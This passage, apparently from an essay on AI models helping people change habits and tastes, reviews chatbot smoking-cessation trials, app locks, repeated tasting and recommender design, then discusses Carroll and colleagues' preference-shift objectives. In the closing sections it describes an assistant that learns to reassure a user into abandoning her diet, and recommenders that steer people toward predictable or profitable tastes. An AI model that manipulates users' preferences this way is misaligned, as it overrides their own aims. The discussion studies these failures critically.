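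The study compared 143 people who used MIBot just before ChatGPT came out with 129 who used the same version six months later. The later group liked it less and found it less empathetic. So a chatbot's results can go out of date even if nobody changes the chatbot, which is a reason to be careful with older trials.

### Trials with a control group

Perski, Crane and colleagues (2019), in *Does the addition of a supportive chatbot promote user engagement*, ran by far the largest trial. They randomly gave some buyers of Smoke Free, a stop-smoking app, a version with a chatbot that checked in twice a day and took them through the standard programme of Britain's stop-smoking services. The rest got the app without it. A month after each person's quit date, the researchers used the app to ask whether they had smoked at all.

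| | With chatbot | Without chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers in the analysis | 5,339 | 51,875 |
| Answered after a month | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| Reported not smoking, counting everyone who didn't answer as a smoker | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Reported not smoking, among those who answered | 79.5% | 73.3% |

If everyone who didn't answer was smoking, the chatbot more than doubled the number of people who quit. But it also doubled the number who answered, perhaps because its messages kept bringing people back to the app where the question appeared. If 73.3% of the chatbot users who answered had quit, the same share as in the other group, the chatbot's measured quit rate would still have been 14.6% against 7.1%, just because more of its users answered.

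The trial had other problems. A coding error changed the share of users who got the chatbot from one week to the next. After assigning people to groups, the researchers excluded 52% of those with the chatbot and 40% of those without it. Perski and colleagues call the evidence on quitting low quality. Their evidence that the chatbot increased app use is stronger, since the app recorded logins automatically and chatbot users logged in about twice as often. The researchers measured behaviour but didn't report on craving, and they didn't check people's answers with a breath or urine test.

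Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation*, randomly assigned smokers to QuitBot, which offered 42 days of short conversations, or to SmokefreeTXT, a text-message programme from the US National Cancer Institute. After three months, 96% of participants answered the researchers' questions. Among people who viewed all the content, 63% of QuitBot users said they hadn't smoked for 30 days, compared with 38.5% of the text group.

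That gap is hard to interpret because it is between 62 people who finished QuitBot and 117 who finished the text programme. People who start smoking again are more likely to abandon a course, so the finishers in both groups were probably doing better than average. QuitBot may well have been harder to finish, since Facebook Messenger, which carried it, sometimes blocked people's access. If so, its finishers may also have been more determined than the text programme's.

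The most convincing evidence on quitting comes from a Spanish trial, *Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population*, which compared a chatbot with the usual help from doctors and nurses in primary care. After six months, biochemical tests showed that 26% of the chatbot group had stopped smoking, compared with about 19% of the usual-care group. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

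*AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* (Liu, Calle and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of five randomised trials in which people offered a chatbot were 29% more likely to have stopped smoking at six months. Of the 58,796 participants, 57,214 almost certainly came from the Smoke Free trial, which followed people for only one month. The other four trials would then have had fewer than 1,600 participants between them.

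These results suggest that a chatbot can help some people quit, though the effect is probably modest. They are limited evidence about current assistants, because the chatbots in these trials were much more limited than ChatGPT or Claude. Bricker and colleagues added a language model to QuitBot only after their trial, when users had complained that it couldn't answer their questions.

### Studies without a control group

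Researchers have also tested chatbots in small studies that gave all participants the same help. Liu and colleagues tested Aipaca, which runs on GPT-4. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, tested BeFreeBot, which runs on GPT-4o. He, Basar and colleagues (2025), in *Chatting your way to quitting*, tested Roby, which mostly uses lines the researchers wrote in advance.

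| Study | People | Help | Result | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 102 smokers who wanted to quit within two weeks | Five weekly sessions with Roby | 18.6% reported not smoking since their quit date; average craving fell from 2.59 to 2.00 | Behaviour and craving |
| Abroms and colleagues | 23 smokers, whether or not they wanted to quit | BeFreeBot and a text-message programme for four weeks | 7 of the 23 reported a week without smoking | Behaviour |
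| Liu and colleagues | 29 smokers | One session of about 30 minutes with Aipaca | Knowledge, confidence and readiness to quit rose | Preparation for quitting, but not behaviour, craving or endorsement |

The 18.6% isn't evidence that Roby caused anyone to quit, because some of these people would have quit anyway. Perski and colleagues estimate that about 15% of quit attempts succeed. The participants in He and colleagues' study were also unusually likely to succeed. They were 25 years old on average, more than half didn't smoke every day, and nearly four in five smoked ten cigarettes a day or fewer.

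Their craving scores are more interesting because few chatbot studies report craving. Roby taught people to treat a craving as a wave that they could wait out for 15 minutes, to rehearse risky situations, and to notice which emotions made them want to smoke. Average craving fell over the five sessions. But cravings also tend to fade in the weeks after someone stops smoking, and the study had no control group to separate that from the effect of the lessons. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes*, a review of older studies, describes another study in which craving fell, but that study compared its quit rate with national figures instead of a control group.

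To test the BeFreeBot chatbot, Abroms and colleagues recruited paid online workers who smoked, without requiring that they want to quit, and had them all set a quit date within a week. This is a reasonable way to test whether the system works, but it can't show that the chatbot helped people become who they wanted to be. BeFreeBot also came with a text-message programme based on ones that already work, so the texts may account for most of the benefit.

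Medicine is better tested than conversation as a way to weaken a craving. Nicotine patches and gum ease withdrawal, and varenicline reduces the craving and the pleasure of smoking. An assistant can help a lot just by telling the smoker about these medicines and suggesting that she talk to a doctor or pharmacist. *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines* (Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) put twelve common questions about quitting to three chatbots. About half of the answers suggested nicotine replacement, and only 14% mentioned other prescription drugs. BeFreeBot, which had official guidance to draw on, later recommended approved medicines in 14 of 16 conversations.

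The coders also found misinformation in 22% of the answers, although some of this is debatable. They counted any recommendation of a method outside US guidelines, such as hypnosis or vaping, as misinformation, but Britain's health service recommends vaping as a way to quit smoking.

### Delays, limits and deposits

The scroller needs different tools because she doesn't mind liking the videos. When people open an app they have chosen to restrict, the phone app One sec makes them wait a moment and offers them the choice not to continue. Ahmed and colleagues cite a field experiment in which 280 people opened their restricted apps 57% less often over six weeks.

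David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen reported in the original 2023 paper that people backed out of about 36% of their attempts to open an app, and that by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. The fall in attempts suggests that the tool weakened the habit of reaching for the app as well as interrupting it. In a second experiment, the option to back out had a larger effect than the delay, and a message asking people to think about what they were doing had no clear effect. Designers should therefore probably add a "close" button rather than a message about mindful phone use.

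The field experiment measured how often people opened an app, but not how long they stayed or whether they still craved it. Someone who opens an app half as often may stay twice as long each time. The experiment also had no control group, its participants had chosen to use the tool, and Riedel is the tool's developer.

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment on digital addiction with about 2,000 American adults. One treatment let people set daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, but most people could snooze a limit they had reached, either immediately or after waiting some minutes. People who could set limits still used Facebook, YouTube and similar apps for 22 minutes a day less than a control group that couldn't, a fall of about 16% that lasted for the twelve weeks of the experiment. Using a model of habit and self-control, the economists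 estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of people's social media use.

Their study measured behaviour through software on people's phones. It also came close to measuring endorsement, through surveys that asked people how far their phone use was from their ideal. The limits narrowed that gap. Most people with access to limits set binding ones without being paid to, so the result is good evidence that the tool helped them do what they wanted.

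A deposit contract lets a person still give in to a habit but makes doing so expensive. The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested one with a bank in the Philippines. Smokers could pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity.

Only about 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed up, but those who received it were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the groups still differed on a surprise test after a year. If the offer helped only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 points (3 divided by 0.11).

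A urine test measures behaviour much better than a survey does, but it can't show whether people still craved cigarettes. Signing the contract is some evidence that a person wanted to quit, since someone who was happy to smoke would have had no reason to risk the money. Most smokers refused the offer, but they may have wanted to quit too and not had money to spare, or guessed, perhaps correctly, that they would lose it. An assistant could mention deposit contracts to a smoker, but it shouldn't push them on someone who is short of money.

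### How strict should a lock be?

Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, argue that every lock creates a dilemma. If it is easy to override, people override it, as when they tap "Ignore Limit" on an iPhone. If they can't override it, they get frustrated and may uninstall it. Strict locks also block things people need. In the team's survey of 606 YouTube users, only 37% of the goals people gave were about spending less time on YouTube. About half involved watching different things, such as more educational videos, and locking the whole app doesn't help with that.

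The team tried a softer approach with 46 people who wanted more control over their YouTube use. Each person used three versions of a video app for one week apiece. Explore opened with recommendations and played the next video automatically. Focus opened with a search box, hid recommendations unless people turned them on, and had no autoplay. Switch let people change between the two whenever they liked. After sessions, people rated their experience from 1 to 7.

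| Version | Median minutes in the week | Feeling of control | Satisfaction | Fit with personal goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 117 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Focus | 145 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Switch | 107 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

People felt that Focus suited their goals better than Explore, although they spent more time in Explore. One participant learned that autoplay had kept them watching far more than they had realised. Switch got the highest ratings, but it was significantly ahead of Focus only on satisfaction. Participants also always used Switch last, after two weeks of getting used to the app, which may have raised its ratings.

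The comparison with Explore is a bit unfair, because the researchers deliberately made Explore distracting. They added the word "viral" to every search, and its recommendations weren't personalised. More importantly, none of the versions stopped people from opening YouTube itself, which they had been watching on their phones for about 87 minutes a day before the study. SwitchTube measured behaviour inside the app, and its question about personal goals is a reasonable measure of endorsement. The study is better evidence for keeping temptations off the opening screen than for any particular level of strictness.

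When a tool intervenes may matter as much as how strict it is. Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, argue that a tool should step in only when someone wants to stop and won't manage it alone. A person who wants to continue will resent the interruption, and a person who was about to stop anyway may resent it too. Psychologists call this reaction reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom.

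Zheng and Choe asked 37 phone users, up to 16 times a day for at least two weeks, whether they should stop or continue using their phones, and compared the answers with how long they kept going. All 37 had said they were interested in cutting down, but the study didn't test a tool to help them do so. The researchers excluded five other people who had expressed the same interest but answered "continue" more than 95% of the time, because their answers seemed to contradict it.

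Those five may have been careless, but they may also have been the people who most needed help. Someone can sincerely want to use her phone less and still want to continue every time she is holding it. A tool that acted only when she wanted to stop would never act. She would do better with a commitment device, which applies a rule she set in advance. The scroller's agreement works this way. She chose the half past eleven limit during the day, and the reminders come that night whether or not she wants them then.

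### Getting round the tool, giving up and relapsing

People get round locks in obvious ways, such as picking up a tablet when the phone locks or buying a single cigarette from a colleague. An assistant can ask in advance how the person would cheat, and most people will know. The scroller might say she would watch on her laptop. She and the assistant can then decide whether the plan should cover the laptop or whether having to get out of bed to fetch it is enough of an obstacle.

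People also soften their own rules. Lukoff and colleagues cite research on HabitLab, a tool that offers interventions of varying difficulty, in which users tended to start with hard ones and gradually move to easier ones, always hoping to go back. Easier interventions can still save more time overall if people keep using them. Suppose a strict lock saves the scroller 60 minutes a night and she deletes it after ten nights, while a mild one saves her 20 minutes a night and she keeps it for sixty. The mild lock saves her 20 hours in total, compared with 10 for the strict one. An assistant might therefore suggest the mildest tool that makes a noticeable difference, and leave the harder ones for people who ask for them. This doesn't settle what the assistant should do when someone asks to remove a lock she chose earlier.

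Dropping out is even more common than cheating. Only 58 of Roby's 102 users completed the programme, and Liu and colleagues report drop-out rates of 14% to 80% in trials of such chatbots. Human services also lose many people. Half of the 49,347 callers in a study of a US state's telephone quitline dropped out during treatment. Novelty also wears off. In a study described by Ahmed and colleagues, smartwatch prompts reduced people's screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks.

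An assistant shouldn't assume that a user who goes silent has failed, since a smoker who has quit has less to talk about, but it shouldn't assume success either. One friendly message asking how things are going, with an easy way to end the plan, is often enough to find out. Repeated messages would bring more replies, as they may have done in the Smoke Free trial, but wouldn't necessarily help anyone.

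Relapse after the help ends is the hardest failure to measure, because most of the chatbot studies stopped after about a month. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did follow people after taking help away. In their other treatment, they paid people to use their phones less for about three weeks, during which use of the targeted apps fell by 56 minutes a day. About two thirds of that effect disappeared soon after the payments stopped. Use was 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. The economists concluded that social media use is partly habit, so using it less for a while makes people want it somewhat less later.

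The Philippine deposit contract had a more lasting effect, which still showed in a surprise test six months after people had got their money back or lost it. This may be because those smokers had already gone through withdrawal, while the phone users could watch a new video within seconds of the payments ending. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, if a tool removes the burger for a month, v is still 4 when the burger returns, unless the craving has faded.

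A person can find out whether an impulse has faded by going without the tool while it is still available. Before the scroller's agreement runs out on 9 November, the assistant could suggest a few nights without the reminders and the grey screen. If she still puts the phone down by half past eleven, she may not need them any more. If she goes back to watching until one, she can renew the agreement that week.

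## Helping someone acquire a taste or an interest

A man who wishes he liked vegetables can't fully judge beforehand what liking them would be worth to him, because he has never liked them. A smoker who wants to quit has more to go on, since she knows what she would be giving up and can often remember life before cigarettes. Commitment devices such as locks and deposits won't help the man much, because he wants to enjoy vegetables as well as eat them.

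### Wanting something one only half understands

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people can sensibly pursue a value before they fully grasp it. In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, she describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. The student senses that the music is worth loving, but she can't yet hear why. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that they stand in for better ones she hopes to have later. For example, the student might promise herself chocolate for getting to the end of a symphony. She knows this is a poor reason to listen to the music, and she hopes to need it less over the term.

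Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person already understands the value of what she is after. If Callard is right, an assistant that asks an aspirant why she wants to change shouldn't expect a very good answer. "People I admire love it, and I feel I'm missing something" may be all she can honestly say.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is more pessimistic. In the usual account of rational choice, a person imagines what each option would be like, decides how much she would value it, and picks the best. Paul argues that this method fails for some experiences because a person can't know what they are like until she has them, and because they change what she cares about, so she will judge the result by different standards from the ones she used to choose it. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. She also imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires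 and say they would never go back. Their testimony is hard to weigh because they now have vampires' tastes. Paul suggests that a person facing such a choice should ask whether she wants to find out who she would become.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has a different answer, which Brown partly adopts. Someone deciding whether to have a child can ask how parenthood turned out for people with similar lives and personalities. Paul worries that this leaves a deeply personal choice to statistics.

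Pettigrew also thinks people should give some weight to the standards of both their present and future selves. Suppose a man rates life as a monk 2 out of 10 now but would rate it 9 once he was a monk, and he would rate his ordinary life 6 throughout. If his present self's ratings have weight w and his future self's have weight 1 − w, life as a monk scores 2w + 9(1 − w), which is higher than 6 only when w is below about 0.43. He can't determine what w should be from the statistics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values may have no common scale, in which case he couldn't do this calculation.

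Callard replies to Paul that people usually make such changes in many small steps rather than in one leap, and that each step teaches them a little more about the value they are pursuing.

### From mushrooms to monasteries

Neither account matters much for small tastes. Paul uses the durian, a strong-smelling fruit, as an example of an experience that teaches someone a new taste without changing what she cares about. Someone who tries it and hates it has lost only five minutes. A man who dislikes mushrooms already knows how they taste and what it is like to enjoy other food. His reason for wanting to like them, that he is missing a lot of good dishes, is also complete. In Callard's terms, he is closer to ambition than to aspiration, and an assistant can start helping him right away.

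Wine and opera come somewhere in between. A beginner can't yet taste or hear much of what she hopes to enjoy, so Callard's account fits her well. She may also stop enjoying the cheap wine she used to love, which is a mild version of Paul's problem.

Both accounts apply fully to a faith or a vocation. In these cases, an assistant should suggest steps that teach the person something and are easy to reverse, such as shadowing a nurse for a week before leaving a bank job to become one. It should also refer the person to others who have left the profession or religion, because those who stayed may be judging it by standards they learned from it.

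Blaise Pascal advised a man who couldn't believe in God to behave like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said. Doing this every week might well make the man feel at home in church, but it wouldn't show that God exists, and an assistant shouldn't present his growing comfort as evidence for God.

### Does repeated tasting work?

Repeated exposure is the simplest way to acquire a taste. People can be wary of a new food, and eating it several times without ill effects makes it familiar. *Repeated exposure and conditioning strategies for increasing vegetable liking and intake* (Appleton, Hemingway and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 43 articles. People who repeatedly tasted a vegetable ended up liking it more than people who hadn't, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.53), or about 0.6 of a point on a nine-point scale. They also ate about 10 grams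 more of it. The effects were only slightly smaller at the longest follow-ups, on average about six weeks after the tasting ended.

These results are less helpful for adults than they look. Of the 27 comparisons of exposure with no exposure, 16 involved babies under seven months old, and the only adults were breastfeeding mothers in a single trial. Appleton and colleagues also judged all but five of the comparisons of liking to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

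In *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, Jakobsen, Byrne and Andersen (2026) tested 70 Danish adults who were unfamiliar with fava beans. They asked each person to eat the beans 12 times in three weeks, either plain, with barbecue spice or with rapeseed oil. Participants rated plain beans from 1 to 9 before and after the three weeks.

| How people ate the beans at home | People | Liking before | Change in liking |
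|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22 | 5.09 | +1.32 |
| With barbecue spice | 25 | 5.12 | −0.24 |
| With rapeseed oil | 23 | 5.04 | −0.22 |

The gain for plain beans is more than twice the average that Appleton and colleagues found, but the trial probably overstates the benefit of plain tasting. Five people dropped out of the plain group and none from the others, and those five may have left because they didn't want to eat more beans. If their liking for beans had not changed, the group's average gain would have been about 1.1. The plain group also took the final test on the dish they had been eating for three weeks, while the others went back to unseasoned beans after three weeks of something tastier. Every group ate beans, so the trial can't show how much ratings would have risen without eating them.

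Nobody in the trial started out hating fava beans, and most people already liked beans in general. The evidence on foods people dislike is weaker. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food*, a systematic review, describes a German study by Maier and colleagues in which 49 babies, about seven months old, got a vegetable they disliked and one they liked on alternate days. After the eighth serving, they ate about as much of the disliked vegetable as of the liked one. By nine months, they liked 63% of the vegetables they had disliked. But the study had no control group, and babies' tastes change quickly.

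In *Eating Veggies Is Fun!*, a pilot at a YMCA in Los Angeles, 50 people raised their average rating of five vegetables they had disliked from 3.1 to 3.6 out of five in four weeks. Their average rating of seven vegetables they already liked fell from 4.0 to 3.8, but that change wasn't statistically significant. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because the foods people rate lowest on one day tend to get higher ratings the next time, whatever happens in between.

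Very bitter foods may need more than repetition. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* covers trials with 7 to 14 tastings. Nearly all the trials succeeded, but in one, repetition worked for cauliflower and failed for Brussels sprouts. Gains also don't spread reliably to similar foods. The Danish adults who came to like fava beans didn't like butter beans any more than before. Appleton and colleagues found that tasting several vegetables raised liking for a new one, but the effect had disappeared by the longest follow-up.

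### Pairing, skill and company

A second method is to pair the food with something the person already likes, in the hope that the liking carries over. An older review, *Increasing vegetable intakes*, reported that pairing with a liked flavour worked in 12 of 14 attempts, so the failure of the barbecue spice isn't conclusive. But eating more of a food may not mean liking it more. In a study described in *Improving Children's Diets by Introducing Fruits and Vegetables in Group-Based Settings*, children ate more raw broccoli when it came with a familiar sauce, but they may have liked the sauce enough to put up with the broccoli.

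Rewards, such as Callard's chocolate, are another kind of pairing. In seven comparisons, all with children aged three to six, rewards increased vegetable intake by about 9 grams more than tasting alone did. Appleton and colleagues cite evidence that rewards may replace real interest only with foods people already like, and that small, delayed rewards avoid this.

Developing skill matters more for learning to like wine or music than beans. A beginner who can't tell two wines apart gets little enjoyment from the difference. *How we learn to like* (Hong, 2025) reviews how people learn to notice such differences. Indonesian tasters at first showed no preference between versions of a spinach dish made with different Korean soybean pastes, but after four tastings they could pick a favorite. As Korean tasters got used to Gorgonzola and other unfamiliar cheeses, they described them as bitter or unbalanced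 less often. In an experiment with beer, extra tasting helped beginners tell brands apart, but learning beer vocabulary didn't.

That last result suggests a limit on how much chatbots can help, since they can supply the vocabulary for describing beer but not the beer itself. Similarly, an assistant can tell someone what to listen for in a string quartet, but she still has to listen to it. Hong also admits that few studies connect finer perception with greater liking. Frequent kimchi eaters prefer more fermented kimchi, for instance, but that may be because people who like it that way eat more of it.

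Company can help too, since people often pick up tastes from those around them. Appleton and colleagues found only three comparisons in which children watched others eat a vegetable, and the results varied so much that it is unclear how much company helps. Company can also bring pressure, so the person should be the one to choose it.

Nearly all this evidence is about food and drink. *Complementary Feeding Strategies to Facilitate Acceptance of Fruits and Vegetables* notes that repeated exposure also makes people like sounds and images more, but learning to love opera takes much longer than getting used to a tune.

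### A plan for learning to like mushrooms

Ashton and Franklin, one of whom is the mushroom-hater, don't say how he might get his wish. An assistant could first ask whether he minds the taste or the texture, because the Danish adults came to like the flavour of fava beans more, but the trial didn't detect the same change for texture. If texture is the problem, he would probably have more success with crisp mushrooms than soft ones.

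Before starting, he rates a plain fried mushroom from 1 to 9 on two different days, so that one bad day matters less. He also rates olives, which he dislikes and won't practise eating. If his rating for olives rises as much as his rating for mushrooms, the plan probably isn't the reason. He then tastes mushrooms three times a week for four weeks, using only shop-bought ones.

| Tastings | Plain mushroom, eaten first | Rest of the meal |
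|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A thin sliver | Mushrooms chopped finely into a sauce he loves |
| 5–8 | A whole slice | Visible pieces in a risotto or on a pizza |
| 9–12 | A forkful, alternating chestnut and oyster mushrooms | Anything he likes, without mushrooms |

He eats some plain mushroom every time because plain tasting worked for the Danish adults. The sauces are included because pairing might also help. The last four tastings alternate because, in experiments that Hong describes, switching between two flavours helped people tell them apart better than tasting each in a separate block. If he wants company, he can invite a friend who loves mushrooms to dinner.

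He can stop whenever he likes, but a few bad tastings are weak evidence that the plan has failed. Parents often give up on a food after fewer than five attempts, and the German babies needed eight. In *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, four tastings were enough for children to like daikon, a white radish, more than before, but older advice suggests as many as 15. So the plan ends after twelve tastings, but he can add up to three more if his last three ratings average at least a point above his starting average. If nothing has changed when the plan ends, the assistant should say so and not propose another mushroom plan.

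It should also tell him what to expect. If he starts at 3, the average gain in the vegetable trials would take him to 3.6, and the gain in the Danish trial would take him to 4.3. Both are below the neutral point of 5, so the most likely good result is that he dislikes mushrooms less.

This man wants to enjoy a whole cuisine, so the assistant needs to test whether he likes the food, not only whether he can tolerate it. Tolerance would be enough if he only wanted to eat a friend's mushroom risotto politely. Ashton and Franklin mention a similar case, an introverted professor who behaves like an extravert when he lectures because he wants to teach well.

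A month after the last tasting, the assistant can ask him to rate a plain mushroom again. If the rating is above 5, he likes it. If it has gone from 2 to 4, he only dislikes it less. This is a better test than how much he eats, because he can finish a plate out of determination. The assistant can also ask whether he has ordered mushrooms when nobody was keeping count, and whether he would be disappointed if the restaurant had run out. These questions set a demanding standard, since even in the successful Danish group, people's craving for more beans rose only from 3.7 to 4.7 out of ten.

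### Feeds that take instructions

Someone learning to love opera needs to come across a lot of it, and recommender systems determine much of what people come across. Some proposed fixes for manipulative recommenders would hinder this. One penalises a system for shifting a person's tastes more than a random selection of items would. Ashton and Franklin object that such rules also block changes the person wants, and that wanted changes can be distinguished from unwanted ones only by her meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about her own preferences.

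An ordinary feed isn't much use to her either. Brown quotes a simplified ranking formula that adds the chance of a like, three times the chance of a comment, ten times the chance of a share and four times the expected viewing time, then subtracts penalties for things like clickbait. Suppose the system measures viewing time in minutes and makes these predictions for her:

| | Like | Comment | Share | Viewing time | Score |
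|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop video | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.5 | 2.36 |
| Aria | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.93 |

The aria doesn't rank first because she doesn't like opera yet, which is why she asked for it. If she could tell the system her aim, it could add a bonus to anything that serves that aim. A bonus of 1.5 would put the aria first. She would also want a limit, such as one aria in every ten videos, and an end date.

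Brown discusses several ways to give users this kind of control. Platforms could survey users about what they want from their feed. They could also open up to middleware, outside services that rank a feed by their own rules, so that someone trying to get into opera might choose one run by a music college. The most flexible option is a conversational recommender. She could tell it in plain words that she wants to learn to love opera and finds long recitatives dull.

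Many people ignore the controls they already have. Brown points out that these are crude, like "See fewer posts like this", and more people might use better ones. Control can also limit discovery. He gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual partly because Netflix and Spotify kept recommending things she would never have asked for. An aspirant likewise can't ask for composers she doesn't yet know, so she should give the system an aim and leave some of the choosing to it.

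She also needs to know why the system chose something. Brown warns that a person may think her feed reflects who she is when it mostly reflects where she lives. If her feed suddenly fills with Puccini, she might conclude that she is becoming an opera lover, when the feed changed only because she moved near an opera house.

### Cheap tastes and profitable ones

A system can lead someone to the wrong taste even when the wish it serves is entirely their own. Ashton and Franklin note that a recommender predicts people better if it makes them more predictable, which others have shown in simulations. Suppose a man asks a music app to help him get into classical music, and the app scores a point each time he comes to like a piece. A soothing piano piece takes three listens and has an 80% chance of winning him over, while a late Beethoven quartet takes twelve listens and has a 40% chance. The piano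 piece averages eight times as many points per listen, so the app plays him a lot of soothing piano.

He may be delighted with it, and soothing piano is a good thing to like. But he could have come to like it without help, and he may now believe that he has learned to love classical music. An app that sells wine could similarly steer a beginner towards the bottles with the highest margin. Someone acquiring a taste is easy to mislead in this way because she can't yet tell a good example from a poor one, whereas a smoker trying to quit would notice at once if her assistant helped her give up something else.

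The best protection is to set the target before the lessons start, with help from a source that has nothing to sell. The man could ask a music teacher for ten pieces and have the app work towards those. The wine drinker could set a price limit and ask the assistant to disclose when it earns a commission. Both should sometimes test themselves away from the app, at a concert somebody else chose or with a bottle from another shop.

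## What to do when the person asks to drop the plan

People who ask for help changing what they want may later ask for the help to stop. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better because she has health problems, and to refuse any request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food.

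The assistant can't follow both of her requests. If it places the order, it defeats the purpose of her first request, which she made for evenings like this one. If it refuses, it may be holding her to a plan she has sensibly given up. The right answer depends largely on whether she is having a lapse she foresaw or has changed her mind.

### The lapse Alice saw coming

Economists attribute many lapses to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. In a simple version, Alice counts an immediate reward in full and halves every later one. Eating a burger is worth 6 to her, and skipping it is worth 10 in better health, which always comes later.

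| When she decides | Burger | Health | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, about Tuesday's dinner | 3 | 5 | Skip the burger |
| Tuesday evening, with the menu open | 6 | 5 | Eat the burger |

On Monday she counts the burger and her health at half their value, because both are still to come. On Tuesday evening she counts the burger at full value and her health still at half. She likes burgers and cares about her health as much as she did the day before.

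Alice gives in on Tuesday if she multiplies later rewards by anything less than 0.6, not just by half, because her health then counts for less than 6. On Monday she plans to skip the burger whatever the multiplier, since it shrinks both rewards in proportion. So she can sincerely resolve to skip it while knowing that she will want to break her resolution, which is a good reason to ask the AI for refusals as well as recipes.

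Real people do this too. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had office workers choose a snack a week ahead and then let them choose again when it arrived. Many who had picked a healthy snack switched. Lapses are especially common with screens. Lukoff and colleagues cite a study in which people said they failed to resist the temptation to use media 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking and for alcohol. If the scroller asks for another hour of videos at twenty to twelve, a lapse is the first explanation to consider.

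### Signs of a change of mind

Suppose Alice wants on Monday to skip Tuesday's burger, but on Tuesday she asks to drop the plan. If this is a lapse, she will probably wish on Wednesday that she had skipped the burger. If she has changed her mind, she will still agree on Wednesday with what she said on Tuesday. An assistant can't know on Tuesday what she will think the next day, but it can look for signs.

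She may have a new reason to drop the plan. Perhaps the diet is making her ill, or her doctor has told her that her blood tests are normal. The reason should be one she would have accepted on Monday. "I've had a horrible day" may be true, but she knew on Monday that she would have horrible days, and the rule was meant for them.

Raising the matter at a calm moment is another sign that she has really changed her mind. If she asks to discuss the rule in general after a large Sunday lunch, present bias is an unlikely explanation, because she isn't being offered a burger. The assistant can also ask again a day or two later to see whether her new view persists.

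All these signs can mislead. Hungry people are good at thinking up reasons, and a person can calmly plan a binge. A difficult moment can also teach her something she couldn't have known when she made the plan. She may discover only on her third night of going to bed hungry that she can't live like this.

A person's persistent wish to drop the plan is misleading if the assistant has influenced it. In the second half of Carroll and colleagues' story, Alice's assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She keeps eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified. Before treating her new view as a change of mind, the assistant should check whether it has been giving her reassurance that she didn't ask for or that wasn't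 true.

### Letting one version of Alice decide

In a DR-MDP, the assistant can change how a person scores its actions, so the designer needs a rule for which of those scores count. Carroll and colleagues call such rules objectives, and four of the ones they compare try to avoid simply following what the person wants now or ends up wanting.

| Objective | Whose scores count |
|---|---|
| Initial reward | Alice as she was when she made the rule |
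| Natural shifts | Alice as she would have become without the assistant |
| Privileged reward | One version of Alice, chosen by the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Alice she could become, each with a veto |

An assistant that maximises initial reward would refuse the burger tonight, and would still refuse one in five years, when her health problems may be gone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he approved of some unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would have come to question them on his own. Asking him about his preferences again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because the encouragement may be the reason he keeps giving the same answer.

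The natural-shifts objective allows for change by using the preferences Alice would probably have by now if she had never had the assistant. Suppose she scores a fast-food order at −2 while she cares about the diet (3 for the burger minus 5 for her health) and at +4 once she has given up on it. If p is the chance that she would have given up by now without help, the order's expected score is 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2. The assistant should place the order once p is above one third.

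That is an odd rule for Alice, who asked for help because she didn't trust herself to keep going alone. An assistant following this objective would start ordering burgers as soon as the chance that she would have failed alone rose above one in three, even if she was doing very well with its help.

With privileged reward, the designer picks one set of scores as the right one. An obvious choice is the scores Alice would give without present bias, which count her health at the full 10 and always favor skipping the burger. That seems reasonable for her, but it requires somebody to decide that her impatience is a mistake, and it isn't a mistake for a woman of ninety who would rather enjoy her dinner than protect her health. Carroll and colleagues accept this objective if the designer chooses well, but they think choosing well is very hard outside simple cases.

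### The reluctant poet

Sticking to someone's first wish can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, in which a man they call Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't working toward this. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

An assistant that maximises initial reward pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because it still uses the scores he gave when he was ambitious. As a poet, he scores each step of his life at −10, which comes to −500 after fifty steps, but the assistant's total doesn't include any of these scores.

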